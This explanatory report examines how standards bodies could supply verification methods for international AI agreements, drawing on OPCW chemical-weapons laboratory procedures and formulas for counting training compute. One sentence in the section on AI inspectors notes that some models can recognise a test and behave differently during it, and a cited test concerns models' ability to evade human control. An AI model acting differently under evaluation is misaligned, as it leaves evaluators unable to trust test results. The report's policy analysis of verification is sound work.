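# Technical standards bodies as hosts for verification methods in international AI agreements

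## What standards bodies do and what an AI agreement would need checked

A technical standard is a document that gives rules or methods for repeated use, such as the shape of a plug or the way a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. Organisations called standards bodies write them through a formal procedure. Most of their work serves trade and industry, but since at least 2019 researchers have asked whether they could also serve international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). An agreement limiting what states and companies do with AI would need ways to measure what they do, and rival governments would have to accept the measurements.

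One proposal illustrates what an AI agreement might need to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, along with dangerous AI research. During training, a model, the program at the core of an AI system, acquires its abilities from data. Training the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips in data centres, often for months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the two governments do not trust each other, a key part of the proposal is verification, which means checking that parties to an agreement keep their commitments.

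### How a voluntary document comes to bind

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the common vocabulary of two of the largest standards bodies, defines a standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that was drafted by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and it need not be unanimous. Engineers also speak of specifications, more detailed documents that state exactly what to build or how to run a test and that may come from a company or laboratory outside the formal bodies.

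Following a standard is voluntary unless something else, such as a law or a contract, requires it. Britain's national standards body published BS 1363, the standard for the British three-pin plug, in 1947. Government regulations made in 1994 require most domestic appliances sold in the country to come with a plug that meets it. Contracts can impose a standard across borders. If a retailer specifies the standard in its purchase order for kettles from a foreign factory, the factory must comply even if its own country's law does not require it to. Members of the World Trade Organization must also base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Without strong pressure from laws, contracts or trade rules, a standard can go unused. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a design for a universal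 plug in 1986, but hardly any country has adopted it apart from Brazil and South Africa, which use versions of it.

According to *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), nominally voluntary standards spread and gain force through existing treaties, national mandates, government purchasing, market incentives and pressure on countries to harmonise their rules. An AI treaty would itself create the obligation by naming the standard that the parties have to follow.

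### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each country, which vote on its drafts. Some are government agencies and others are private associations. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works the same way for electrical and electronic technology, with a national committee for each country. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology. Its subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which dates from 2017, writes their AI standards, and national delegations make the decisions there too.

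Governments are represented directly in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Companies may join and contribute, but member states have the final say. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which volunteers draft and vote on standards, either as individuals or for their companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols of the internet, has no formal membership. Anyone may join a working group, and the chairs judge when the group has reached "rough consensus". Industry consortia are groups of companies that pay to belong and make decisions among themselves. One of them, the Trusted Computing Group, wrote a specification for a security chip that ISO and IEC later adopted as an international standard.

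These organisations also differ in voting rules and speed, but the most visible difference for a treaty negotiator is who holds the seats. A government can instruct its delegation at the ITU but can at most encourage its engineers at the IETF. Cihon also counts treaty organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency among the bodies that write international standards. He separates the international bodies from the consortia and open-source projects whose software becomes a standard through wide use, arguing that only the international bodies have experience monitoring and enforcing standards around the world.

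### The four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into four subgoals. Their analysis rests on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and it covers only large-scale computing, by which they mean the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Two of the subgoals concern what the inspected party (the state or company whose conduct is under review) declares about its own activities:

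- The declared models, and their outputs, came about as claimed. If a developer states that a certain model resulted from certain code and data, the verifier (the party that does the checking) might repeat a part of the training on trusted machines and compare the results.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require. A rule could, for example, demand a test of how much a model would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction.

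The other two concern what the inspected party may have left out:

- The declarations account for all the use of known data centres. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting: the verifier estimates how much computing a site could have done, for instance from its power consumption, and checks that the declared uses add up to the total.
- No hidden data centres exist, nor any large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work.

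If an agreement leaves out any one of these checks, a state could get around the others. For example, it could pass every test on the models it declares while secretly training a forbidden model in the same building, or in one that inspectors don't know about.

To meet the four subgoals, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, which could log what the chips do. Two more use external devices, one with network taps that intercept the data passing between chips and the other with sensors that record physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. In principle, a complete version of any single layer could verify compliance, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses, but none is complete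 today. States could start using whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know of a violation and on how loyal and how good at lying those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features and external devices until research on them has made substantial progress.

A written method that both sides share would help with some subgoals much more than others. For each subgoal, the table below shows what such a document could settle and what would have to come from elsewhere.

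| Subgoal | What a shared method could fix | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models came about as claimed | Which records the developer keeps, which part of the training the verifier repeats, how closely the results must match | Knowledge that staff falsified the records from the start |
| Declared models have the required properties | How to run a test, score it and report the result | Proof that the model under test is the one in use |
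| Known data centres are fully accounted for | Where meters go, how to calibrate them, how to convert readings into operations | Permission to enter the site |
| No hidden data centres exist | A common format for chip inventories | The location of a site that its owner conceals |

The difference comes from who has to cooperate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a state cannot reliably learn from outside what another state's computers are calculating. Satellites and spies can reveal roughly what the other state is doing, such as investing in chips and power supply. The first three subgoals therefore need the inspected party's active help, and both sides have to know in advance what that help involves. A party that hides a data centre will not follow any procedure there, so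 finding it depends on intelligence agencies, satellite images and whistleblowers, although an agreed inventory of chips would at least show how many are missing.

Baker and colleagues assign people-based sources to all four subgoals, so whistleblowers matter for the first three too. They are the most likely to reveal that an inspector was given false records. A shared procedure also helps when an inspection fails. A party that is breaking the rules may refuse to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as itself a violation. The agreement would then have to state exactly what the party had to provide.

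### Method, limit and verdict

Enforcing a drunk-driving law with breath tests involves three separate decisions. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, an intergovernmental body, publishes requirements for the instruments that measure alcohol in breath. Each country sets its own legal limit, and countries with very different limits can use the same instrument. A court decides whether a particular driver broke the law.

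An AI agreement needs the same three parts: a method for measuring a quantity, a limit on its value, and a verdict on whether a party has complied. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model's training must take fewer than X operations, or that the model must score below Y on a certain risk test. The method covers how to count the operations and run the test, and X and Y are the limits. Choosing the limits requires judging which risks are tolerable, and Baker and colleagues stress that a state could verify such a rule perfectly and still not know whether it makes anyone safer. Standards bodies have experience with methods, but they have no mandate from governments to decide how much AI a state may build or to declare that it has cheated.

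The verdict on compliance is especially hard to delegate because no authority above the states can settle a dispute. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States and Russia accused each other of violations. An agreed method can limit such a dispute to what was measured, but someone still has to decide what follows from the results.

A measurement method is harder to separate from the limit it checks than the breath test suggests. Large training runs often calculate some intermediate values twice, because this takes less memory than storing them. Suppose a treaty allows 10²⁵ operations and a developer's run performs 1.1 × 10²⁵, of which 0.2 × 10²⁵ are repeats. The run is 10 per cent over the limit if the method counts every operation, but legal if it leaves out repeats, because the count falls to 0.9 × 10²⁵. The engineers who write the counting rule could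 in effect move the limit, so governments could not treat the drafting as a purely technical matter. They would have to set the limit for a particular version of the method.

### Earlier proposals to use standards

Cihon made an early and detailed case for using standards to govern AI. He argues that international standards bodies already know how to build agreement among experts and spread the result, and that standards have brought cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. He also expects standards to build trust between competitors. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard gives others partial information about its practices without letting them inspect it, and an agreement on definitions or measurements can lead to a stricter one later. His examples are the nuclear test ban treaties and the protection of the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention provided a framework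 and the Montreal Protocol followed with obligations that countries enforced.

Cihon wrote about safe development in general, and verification between hostile governments requires more than he set out to provide. Rivals learn something from a company's commitment to a standard only if they believe it. Cihon also noted that market forces spread standards for products, because buyers ask for them, but give little reason to adopt standards for fundamental research and other activities far from any sale. This weakness matters for verification because few customers would pay extra for a data centre that foreign inspectors can audit. Demand for such a standard would have to come from governments, and Cihon saw a need for concerted efforts by the AI community and others outside it. In 2019 the leading AI laboratories that shared his concerns were not taking part in standards work. He recommended,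 among other things, that outside groups develop some standards independently and then transfer them to an international body under its existing procedures.

A year later, *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), called for standards as an arms control measure for AI systems that advise military commanders. The standards would cover properties such as predictability and explainability (how well people can understand why a system produced its output). In a crisis, one government could then tell another that the AI in a particular system complies with a particular standard, and both would know what that meant. Certifying a system would involve early contact with its future users, tests in which a team plays the adversary, training for the whole chain of command, a clear statement of the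 permitted uses, and recertification as the technology and its surroundings change.

This outline is sensible as a basis for confidence between allies or for a country's own purchasing, but rivals would find it harder to use. A government could show outsiders test results and a statement of permitted uses, whereas repeated certification by a foreign body would need lasting access to military software. Persi Paoli and colleagues did not propose such access. They judged the AI standards then in preparation at ISO too unrefined and too little used to certify military systems. They also warned that inspectors cannot count algorithms as they count missiles. In their view, verifying intangible technologies has to resemble risk assessment and statistically meaningful spot checks more than strict bookkeeping.

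Harack and colleagues have since compared how far states could verify different kinds of agreement. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, armed forces and intelligence services use AI for secret purposes, and treaties may have to cover even those uses. They rated rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, while the rating for AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

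Part of the reason is that chips are physical objects, so controls are easier to place on them than on data or algorithms. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would install verification devices in data centres and send sensitive calculations to a separate facility that both sides have inspected. Weapons are harder to check because a drone or missile moves about, and the details that would prove how its software behaves are often the ones an enemy most wants. These ratings are expert judgements, and the data-centre scheme still has to be built and tested. But the ratings suggest that shared methods would be useful for measuring large-scale computing well before they could help check how weapons behave.

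### The diplomacy as of December 2026

Governments discussed AI risks a good deal in the second half of 2026, but none of their publicly known agreements includes a verification method. China and the United States had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and took up the subject again when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification, intent, access and security among the concerns that could endanger the new talks.

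On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the AI dialogue with China was now established and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said such a system would not require mutual trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and an incident channel at their summit in Washington later that week. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, public statements still left open who would staff it and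 what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

A channel of this kind transmits what a government chooses to report, and nobody checks the report. It could still use a standard for classifying incidents, which Sun mentioned, and standards bodies routinely write documents like a common scale of severity. Such a scale would not ensure that governments respond when contacted. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

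The plan closest to a verification method concerns model testing. Before the presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had called shared approaches to testing one of the most valuable possible results of the talks, citing tests for the ability to discover new pathogens and to evade human control. If the two governments compare their practices, they may find that they test for the same danger in incompatible ways. To check each other's results they would need an evaluation protocol, a written procedure for running a test and for scoring and reporting its results, but they have announced no plan to write one.

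After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave more than one version of a further agreement, on military AI. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also of a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second commitment is far narrower than the first. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The agreement also falls in the area that Harack and colleagues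 rated hardest to verify.

Governments have also spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2019 the treaty's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Persi Paoli and colleagues called these the most significant achievement of the talks up to 2020, but said they fell short of fully developed norms. The principles contain no method for checking whether a state follows them.

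Researchers outside government have addressed verification more directly. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and European authors. It draws on past cooperation between the United States and China and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues present these as possibilities at different stages of maturity, and expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. They also examine how to turn a goal of AI governance into a concrete claim that somebody can check. An inspector can check that a model scored below a stated value in a stated test, provided that both governments have agreed how to run the test, but cannot check the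 statement that the model is safe.

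## How chemical weapons verification divides methods, limits and verdicts

Rival governments already share tests of this kind for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they comply, and its inspectors collect the evidence. When samples need more thorough analysis than the inspectors can do on site, the OPCW sends them to national laboratories, many of them military, in countries including the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

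In chemical weapons verification, different groups set the limits, maintain the methods and reach the verdicts. States wrote the limits into the treaty. Its annexed lists, called schedules, name particular toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, for purposes such as medical research and protection. No state may use any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The OPCW's staff, called the Technical Secretariat, maintain the methods with help from national experts. The verdict on a state's compliance comes from two political bodies, an Executive Council of 41 states and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote.

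### The path of a sample

When inspectors at a chemical plant want to know what a reactor contains, staff of the plant or the inspected government draw the sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence, unless the two sides have agreed in advance that the inspectors will do it. In the procedure the OPCW describes, the inspectors then prepare eight portions. They give one to the inspected state as a reference, use two for analysis on site and keep five in case off-site laboratories need them. If the state doubts the result, its own chemists can analyse the same material.

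To analyze samples on site, the inspectors bring an instrument that separates a mixture into its compounds and breaks each compound into fragments. Software then compares the pattern of fragment masses with those in a reference database. Representatives of the inspected state may watch. Because a plant may also make products whose composition is a trade secret, the inspectors can set the software to display only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty.

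The team leader may then recommend off-site analysis to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and has primary responsibility under the convention for the security of samples. The inspectors seal the containers and record every handover in a chain of custody, which must show who held the sample at each moment. In one case described by the OPCW (2003), a staff member escorted an organic liquid by road from Luxembourg to The Hague, where the head of the OPCW's own laboratory took charge of it.

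The OPCW laboratory repacks the sample and adds two others, a matrix blank and a control. The matrix blank is similar material, such as clean soil or water, without any relevant chemicals. If an outside laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, it has probably contaminated its equipment. The control contains chemicals that the OPCW laboratory has added, and an outside laboratory that overlooks one of them may have overlooked something in the real sample too.

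Controls can also cause confusion when results leak. In 2018 the OPCW had samples from Salisbury, England, analysed after someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal there. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The Director-General replied that the OPCW's laboratory had deliberately put a precursor of BZ in the control sample, and that it had nothing to do with the material from Salisbury.

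The Director-General chooses the outside laboratories, and the convention requires at least two. They work under confidentiality agreements, and according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories contribute to a particular case. The Secretariat compiles their results. If the two laboratories disagree, a third can test the remaining portions. The final inspection report includes the results and details of the equipment and methods used.

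If the report raises doubts about compliance, the Executive Council discusses them with the state concerned and can ask it to correct the problem. The Council can also refer the case to the Conference, which may suspend some of the state's rights. Either body can bring a grave case to the United Nations. Governments decide whether a state has broken the treaty, drawing on the chemists' findings about what was in the containers.

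### How a laboratory earns its designation

Only laboratories that the Director-General has designated may receive these samples. Any laboratory in a member state can apply, but it must first be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard. Accreditation is formal recognition from a competent outside body that a laboratory can do specified tests. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for all testing and calibration laboratories, such as staff training, instrument calibration, method validation and record keeping, but it does not specify how to detect particular chemicals such as sarin.

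A candidate must also do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents only the organiser knows. Havva Atas, who heads Türkiye's designated laboratory, explains that each participant receives two sets of samples, each with a matrix blank and a control, as in a real case. The tests also let the OPCW try out analytical methods, reporting criteria and transport arrangements.

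The grades follow a fixed scale. A laboratory gets an A if it identifies every chemical the organisers added and supplies enough data to support each identification. It gets a B if it misses one, a C if it misses more than one but identifies over half, and a D if it identifies fewer than half. If it reports a relevant chemical that was not in the samples, it gets an F, however well it did otherwise. An F with an asterisk means the laboratory did not submit its report on time.

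The grades depend heavily on supporting data. In the 58th test, the OPCW (2026) reported, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but received a D because it supplied insufficient data for any of them. In the 57th test, the OPCW (2025) reported, an Algerian laboratory identified six of the seven with sufficient data but also reported a chemical that the organisers classed as a false positive, and it received an F. The scale is severe because a false positive in a real case could lead to an accusation against an innocent state.

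The table shows the grades from these two tests and from the 56th, which the OPCW (2025) covers in a separate evaluation. It leaves out trial participants, who receive no grade, and the laboratories that helped run each test.

| Test | Participants | A | B | C | D | F or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th (2024–25) | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 57th (2025) | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 58th (2025–26) | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

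Fewer than a third of the 66 results were A grades. Some participating laboratories have not yet been designated, so the figures do not describe the designated network alone, but they show that accreditation to a general standard is a weak predictor of performance on this task.

To win and keep designation, a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its last three grades must be all As or two As and a B. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. The others were in Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Poland, Romania, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. A separate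 scheme covers laboratories that analyse blood, urine and other biomedical samples.

Four of the 29 laboratories were temporarily suspended, meaning they kept their designation but could not receive real samples. The OPCW does not name them, but exactly four laboratories on its list had recent grades that fell short of the rule: one of India's two, and those of Japan, Poland and Romania. Only one laboratory was suspended in September 2023, when the OPCW (2023) listed 26, and only one in August 2024, when its *Status of Laboratories* (2024) listed 30.

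The Japanese laboratory, part of the army's chemical school, illustrates how the rule works. Its first two grades were a C in the 50th test, in 2021, and an A in the 51st. The table lists its later grades, leaving out two tests it did not take part in.

| Test | Grade | Last three grades | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd (2022) | A | C, A, A | No |
| 53rd (2023) | A | A, A, A | Yes |
| 56th (2024) | C | A, A, C | No |
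| 57th (2025) | C | A, C, C | No |
| 58th (2025) | B | C, C, B | No |

In the 56th test, the laboratory identified six of the eight chemicals. Identifying one more would have earned it a B and kept it within the rule. After the 58th test, it had a B and needed an A in each of its next two tests to reach two As and a B. Even after three perfect results, a single poor one can therefore exclude a laboratory from real cases for more than a year.

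Building such a laboratory takes much longer. Algeria asked the OPCW for help in 2014, and its chemists trained at the Finnish institute that specialises in this work. When the laboratory was designated ten years later, the OPCW (2024) announced that the network now reached every continent. After its F in 2025, the laboratory no longer appeared on the list, which gives no reason, and Africa again had no designated laboratory.

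Laboratories from rival states also test each other. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, which had identified the Salisbury poison as a Novichok nerve agent, prepared the samples for the 56th test. A Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the answers. One of the eight chemicals was a breakdown product of the Novichok A-234, and both Russian laboratories identified all eight and received As. An American army laboratory evaluated the next test. In the 58th, which South Korean and Spanish laboratories helped to run, all the participants from China, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States received As. In telecoms, by contrast, American regulators have moved to exclude Chinese test laboratories.

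Laboratories in rival states also work on real cases. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that satisfactorily analyses real samples, including the controls hidden among them, can receive an automatic A in the next test. Six laboratories received their grade this way in the 56th round, including one each in China, Iran and the United States. The list does not include the cases they worked on.

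### Why states kept the chemical methods

Outside standards bodies supply the general standards, ISO/IEC 17025 for the laboratories and ISO/IEC 17043 for organisations that run proficiency tests. The Dutch accreditation council has accredited the OPCW's laboratory under ISO/IEC 17043. The OPCW handles everything specific to chemical weapons itself. Four internal documents cover how to organise a test, prepare the samples, evaluate the results and report them. The OPCW revised all four in April 2025, a year after the previous revisions, whereas ISO and IEC took 12 years to replace the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025.

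The OPCW also keeps the reference database that inspectors compare their readings against. A Validation Group of chemists reviews each set of data, and the Executive Council then approves it. Governments nominate the chemists through the national authorities that implement the convention, but the chemists need not work for a designated laboratory (OPCW, 2025).

The convention makes the Director-General responsible for certifying the laboratories and overseeing the standardisation of their equipment and procedures. It does not explain why states preferred this to an ISO committee, but the way the system works suggests several reasons, of which the most important is probably control over what inspectors can find. A database entry lets an inspector recognise a chemical during a visit, so each addition affects every state with a chemical industry. Governments decide on additions themselves in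 the Executive Council, whereas private associations would hold some of the votes at ISO.

There was also little for ISO to gain. Standards for industrial products have thousands of users who buy the documents and send experts to revise them, whereas only about 30 laboratories need to identify the remains of a nerve agent to the OPCW's criteria. Few chemists are allowed to handle such agents. Much of the work was also under way before the treaty existed. Finland began a research project on verification methods in the 1970s, and laboratories from several countries were comparing their results by 1989, four years before the convention opened for signature. Transferring the work to ISO would have taken it away from the people who knew how to do it.

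Speed is a less convincing reason. The test documents change quickly, but the Validation Group had evaluated about 350 sets of data on unscheduled chemicals that it had not yet sent to the Council, and it decided to review them again. In another report, the OPCW (2025) noted that nobody since 2015 had comprehensively analysed which data the database most needed. Treaty organisations and standards committees can both fall behind because they depend on specialists with other jobs.

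### What the methods settled in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. When reports of chemical attacks continued, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to identify the attacker.

On 4 April 2017 an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The mission considered the site too dangerous to visit. Its members watched doctors take samples from the dead during autopsies in Turkey, and they obtained soil and other material from people who had been at the site. The Syrian government later supplied its own samples. Designated laboratories found sarin or its characteristic traces in material from all these sources, and the mission concluded that people had been exposed to sarin or a similar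 substance.

Russia, Syria's ally, objected mainly to parts of the investigation outside the laboratory. Its officials said inspectors should have collected samples themselves, at the crater and at the air base from which the aircraft had allegedly taken off. They argued that material from groups close to the opposition had no reliable chain of custody, and that the crater suggested a device on the ground more than a bomb dropped from the air. The mission acknowledged that it could not trace the soil samples to the moment of collection. It relied on agreement between independent sources, and Syria's allies could not easily dismiss the Syrian government's own samples.

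Scientific advisers to the OPCW had argued that the procedures of designated laboratories protect off-site analysis "from any suggestion of tampering". That protection begins only when the OPCW receives a sample. At Khan Shaykhun, the chain of custody was weak before that point, so improving the laboratories could not have fixed the problem.

A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations did have a mandate to identify attackers. It compared impurities in the sarin with Syria's former stock of a key ingredient, found a match, and in October 2017 held the Syrian government responsible. Russia rejected the finding and used its UN Security Council veto to end the body's work. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria, through a new Investigation and Identification Team. Russia objected that the convention gave the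 OPCW no such power and that the decision intruded on the Security Council's authority. Supporters cited the Conference's power under the convention to oversee implementation and review compliance.

An attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 caused a different kind of dispute. This time the inspectors reached the site and took samples. They found no nerve agent, and in March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that states may legally own, and after release it soon reacts with its surroundings, leaving compounds that can have other origins. The mission therefore had to interpret the laboratory results together with witness accounts, medical evidence and engineering studies of two gas cylinders found at the site.

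An OPCW inspector argued in a leaked assessment that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Russia cited the assessment as proof that the attack was staged and that the OPCW had suppressed dissent. The Director-General answered in 2020 that the two former inspectors who disputed the report had not had all the evidence, and he stood by its conclusions. In 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The team also examined the claim of staging and found no concrete information to support it. Russia rejected this report as well.

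The political bodies could act without Russia's agreement because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of precedents for AI agreements, notes that Syria lost certain rights under the convention. The Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in 2021, but the government continued to reject the team's authority. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities accepted the team's mandate for the first time (OPCW, 2026). The work is unfinished. The catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a 157th report on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons programme, from October 2026.

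The agreed methods limited these arguments. Governments that disputed almost everything else about Khan Shaykhun could not easily deny that the samples contained sarin. But the methods could not prove where a sample came from, and they helped less at Douma, where the offence was using a legal substance as a weapon. AI verification will often raise the same problem as Douma, because the same chips and many of the same models serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

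### What an AI inspector could divide and test again

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. They argue that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. This fairly describes broad questions about safety, but narrower questions about a particular model or training run are in some respects closer to those in chemistry.

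A finished model is easier to divide among laboratories than a chemical sample. It is a file of numbers, called weights, and every copy is identical. A short digital fingerprint of the file can serve as a seal, because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Two laboratories could test the same model repeatedly without using it up. The equivalent of a matrix blank would be a model known to lack a dangerous ability. For a control, the organiser could secretly train such an ability into a model and see whether the laboratories find it. A proficiency test could work in the same way.

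A laboratory can analyse a few millilitres of contaminated water without gaining a weapon, but a laboratory that receives an AI model's weights has the whole model. The model would therefore probably have to stay in a secure facility while two independent teams came to test it. Unlike chemical samples, some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so both teams might agree on a result and be wrong.

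A training run is an event, so a verifier cannot divide it like a physical sample. The nearest equivalent is the developer's records, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals. A verifier could repeat part of the training, as Baker and colleagues proposed, by starting from one saved copy and checking whether the result matches the next. Even an honest repetition can deviate slightly because of small differences in how chips round numbers. The records also come from the party under suspicion, and, as with the soil from Khan Shaykhun, the verifier did not witness their history.

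The use of computing power is hardest to reconstruct afterwards. British chemists identified traces of mustard gas and sarin in soil collected in 1992 from a Kurdish village in Iraq, four years after the attack. Chips keep no such residue, so after a month, a chip that helped to train a forbidden model may look identical to one that answered customers' questions. Power meters and network taps could supply the missing evidence, and each side could keep its own signed copy of the readings, much as an inspected state keeps its portion of a chemical sample. But the parties would have to install these devices before the training began.

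## Specifying how to count training compute

The parties have to agree on what to count before they install meters in a data centre. Developers can calculate training compute from either the design of the model or the chips that trained it. Both calculations take only a few multiplications, but agreeing on the conventions behind them is harder.

### Two formulas

A language model learns by predicting text, which developers divide into tokens (words or parts of words). Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each token, the chips carry out a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve it. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for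 every token, this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula ignores some smaller calculations, such as part of the computation that relates tokens to each other in long texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a more detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

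The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the highest number of operations per second it could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and in language-model training it is typically between 20 and 60 per cent.

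By the first formula, training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in total. The run then takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days.

The two methods give similar results when developers disclose all the inputs, but the estimates can differ by a factor of up to two when outsiders have to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, because a false figure may then conflict with the other. Reporting both is a weak check against a developer determined to cheat, who can make two false figures agree.

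If a regulator has to choose, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method, partly because developers guard a model's design and dataset size more closely than the number of chips they used. But a log of chip use does not show what each operation was for, so if a rule excludes certain kinds of work from the count, the hardware method cannot easily confirm how much of that work took place.

### One run, four totals

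Recomputation, which means calculating intermediate values twice to save memory, is one such kind of work. If the developer of the imaginary model repeats the whole forward pass, each token requires eight operations per parameter instead of six. This raises the total by a third, to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without making the finished model more capable.

In the hardware formula, this difference depends on how "utilisation" is defined. Model FLOP utilisation includes only unique operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation also includes repeated ones. For the same chips over the same 104 days, the first would be 40 per cent and the second about 53 per cent, so a reporting form would have to specify which one to report.

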